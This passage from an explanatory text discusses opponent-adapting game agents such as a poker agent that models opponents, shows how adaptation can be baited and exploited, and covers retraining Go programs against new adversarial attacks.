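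### Agents that learn about their opponent

A person who loses to a trick can play differently in the next game. AlphaExploitem is a poker agent designed to do the same. One part of its network handles the current hand, as in an ordinary poker agent. Another part takes in every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent, summarizes each hand, and combines the summaries into a description of how the opponent plays. The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and scripted players with obvious faults, such as raising or folding almost every time.

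Murgoci and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its memory by hiding earlier hands from it. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds (the standard stake) per hand against the faulty players from its training, but only 0.54 without the history. Against 12 faulty players it had never played, it won 1.16 with the history and 0.52 without. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, though it did not quite reach equilibrium play.

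This imitates adaptation, and the results with new opponents suggest that the agent learned to recognise styles of play, not just individual players. But nearly all of those opponents kept the same strategy, and the evaluation included no opponent that learned or tried to mislead the agent.

Adapting to exploit an opponent makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly. An agent that shifts a share λ of its play from the equal mix to paper gains λ/4 per round on average. If the opponent then switches to playing only scissors, the agent loses λ per round. An opponent could therefore favor rock at first to draw the agent toward paper, then switch to scissors.

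An agent that always plays the best response to its opponent's past average is more predictable and so even easier to exploit. Somebody who knows this rule, called fictitious play, can work out the agent's next choice and win every round. The rule is a good way to find the equal mix in training but a terrible way to play against a clever opponent. The experiment with two buttons showed that people can be exploited in a similar way. One safeguard is to stay close to equilibrium play and risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

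*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains how an agent adapts. Its network learns an update rule, which changes the agent's strategy over a series of games. In each of six training rounds, a new exploiter trains against the current rule, seeing the agent's strategy and choosing its own after the agent has updated. The rule then trains against a mixture of these exploiters, copies of itself, simpler learners and fixed strategies. This is like PSRO, except that the exploiters attack how the agent learns. The method is a sensible defence against bait, but only against the kinds that the exploiters discover, and the games involved are far simpler than Go.

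### Updating a defence after an attack

A Go program could also adapt between games by training on new attacks as people use them. The nine-round experiment suggests that this would take fairly little computation. Each defender took an average of about 31 processor-days to train, which is less than eight hours with 100 processors. A program could therefore have a defence on the same day it lost to a new attack, although a person might need only a game or two to adapt.

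That estimate assumes the defender can play the attacker as often as it needs to. If the developers had only records of a few lost games, they would have to start practice games from positions in those games, as KataGo's developers did, and rely on the network to find the defence by playing itself. They would also have to limit how much the program trained on attacks, to protect its ordinary play. If the program trained on its defeats automatically, an attacker who knew this could flood it with one kind of attack while preparing a different one.
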